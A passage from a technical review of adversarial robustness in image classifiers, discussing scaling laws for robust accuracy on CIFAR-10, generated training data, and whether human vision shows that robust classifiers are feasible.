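More generated data does not help indefinitely. Prach and Lampert found that the trend from their subsets continued with up to a million generated images, but the gains of their 1-Lipschitz networks eventually shrank when the networks stayed the same size. A larger LipNeXt network without generated data had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) put the gain in certified accuracy at up to 8 points and doubt that it can grow without limit.

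### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For a given image quality, they fitted the loss with

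A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. It trained on 300 million distinct generated images, compared with at most 50 million in earlier work. The gain was roughly one point per doubling of the data, even though the network was also larger. Their fitted law levels off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

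Their best network used about 10^21 operations, and under the fitted law the best training set size grows as about the 0.52 power of computation. A billion times more computation would then require about 50,000 times more images, for a total on the order of 10^13. That is far more than any existing dataset contains, but tiny next to the 10^31 images that Prach and Lampert estimate for nearest neighbours. Both figures are negligible beside a number with 2,148 digits.

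The estimate extends the law across nine orders of magnitude of computation, for one dataset and one family of networks. A better training method could change the estimate, as LipNeXt did for certified accuracy.

Larger datasets of real photographs also bring slow gains. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attack success rate, again about one point per doubling. However, the attacks were visible changes such as geometric patterns and altered styles, with no limit on distance, so the results are weak evidence about small perturbations. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effects of model size and data are hard to separate.

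### Does human vision prove that robust learning is feasible?

Prach and Lampert infer from human eyesight that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many image tasks. Their inference is persuasive for typical perturbations, but nobody has measured human robust error as we have defined it. Measuring it would require searching the ball around each image for the change that best fools a particular person, and AutoAttack cannot be run on people.

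Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and three members of the team classified the altered versions. Their average accuracy was 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set is about 90%, close to where the scaling law levels off. With help from the language model GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

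The study tested only three people, all from one research team, and its attack targeted the network, so an attack designed for people could lower their accuracy further. The study still suggests that human vision falls short of 100% robust accuracy at this radius. This is consistent with the separation Yang and colleagues measured, because the altered images are not in the dataset and the usual robust error keeps the original label even when the picture has come to look like something else.

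Human vision is also weak evidence about how many examples a network needs. Someone who saw ten different images every waking second for twenty years would see about 4 billion, few of them with a label. The packing bound applies to people too, so if they are robust after so few images, the labels of natural images must be far from the worst case. But people start with a visual system shaped by evolution, and they see objects move and turn, so their success does not show that a network could learn the same thing from 50,000 labelled photographs.

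Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, adjusted random noise until a network assigned the resulting image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer directions were more robust, but even the most robust networks assigned classes with high confidence to many images that mean nothing to a person.

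The link with robustness is partly built into the method. If tiny changes can fool a network, the search ends after barely changing the noise, so the images still vary in almost every direction. The experiment still shows how much a network must get right in regions with no training examples.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including 17 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, and concludes that robustness does not make a network categorize images as people do. A learner may therefore find a robust classifier without copying human vision, and we cannot use human performance to estimate how many examples that would take.
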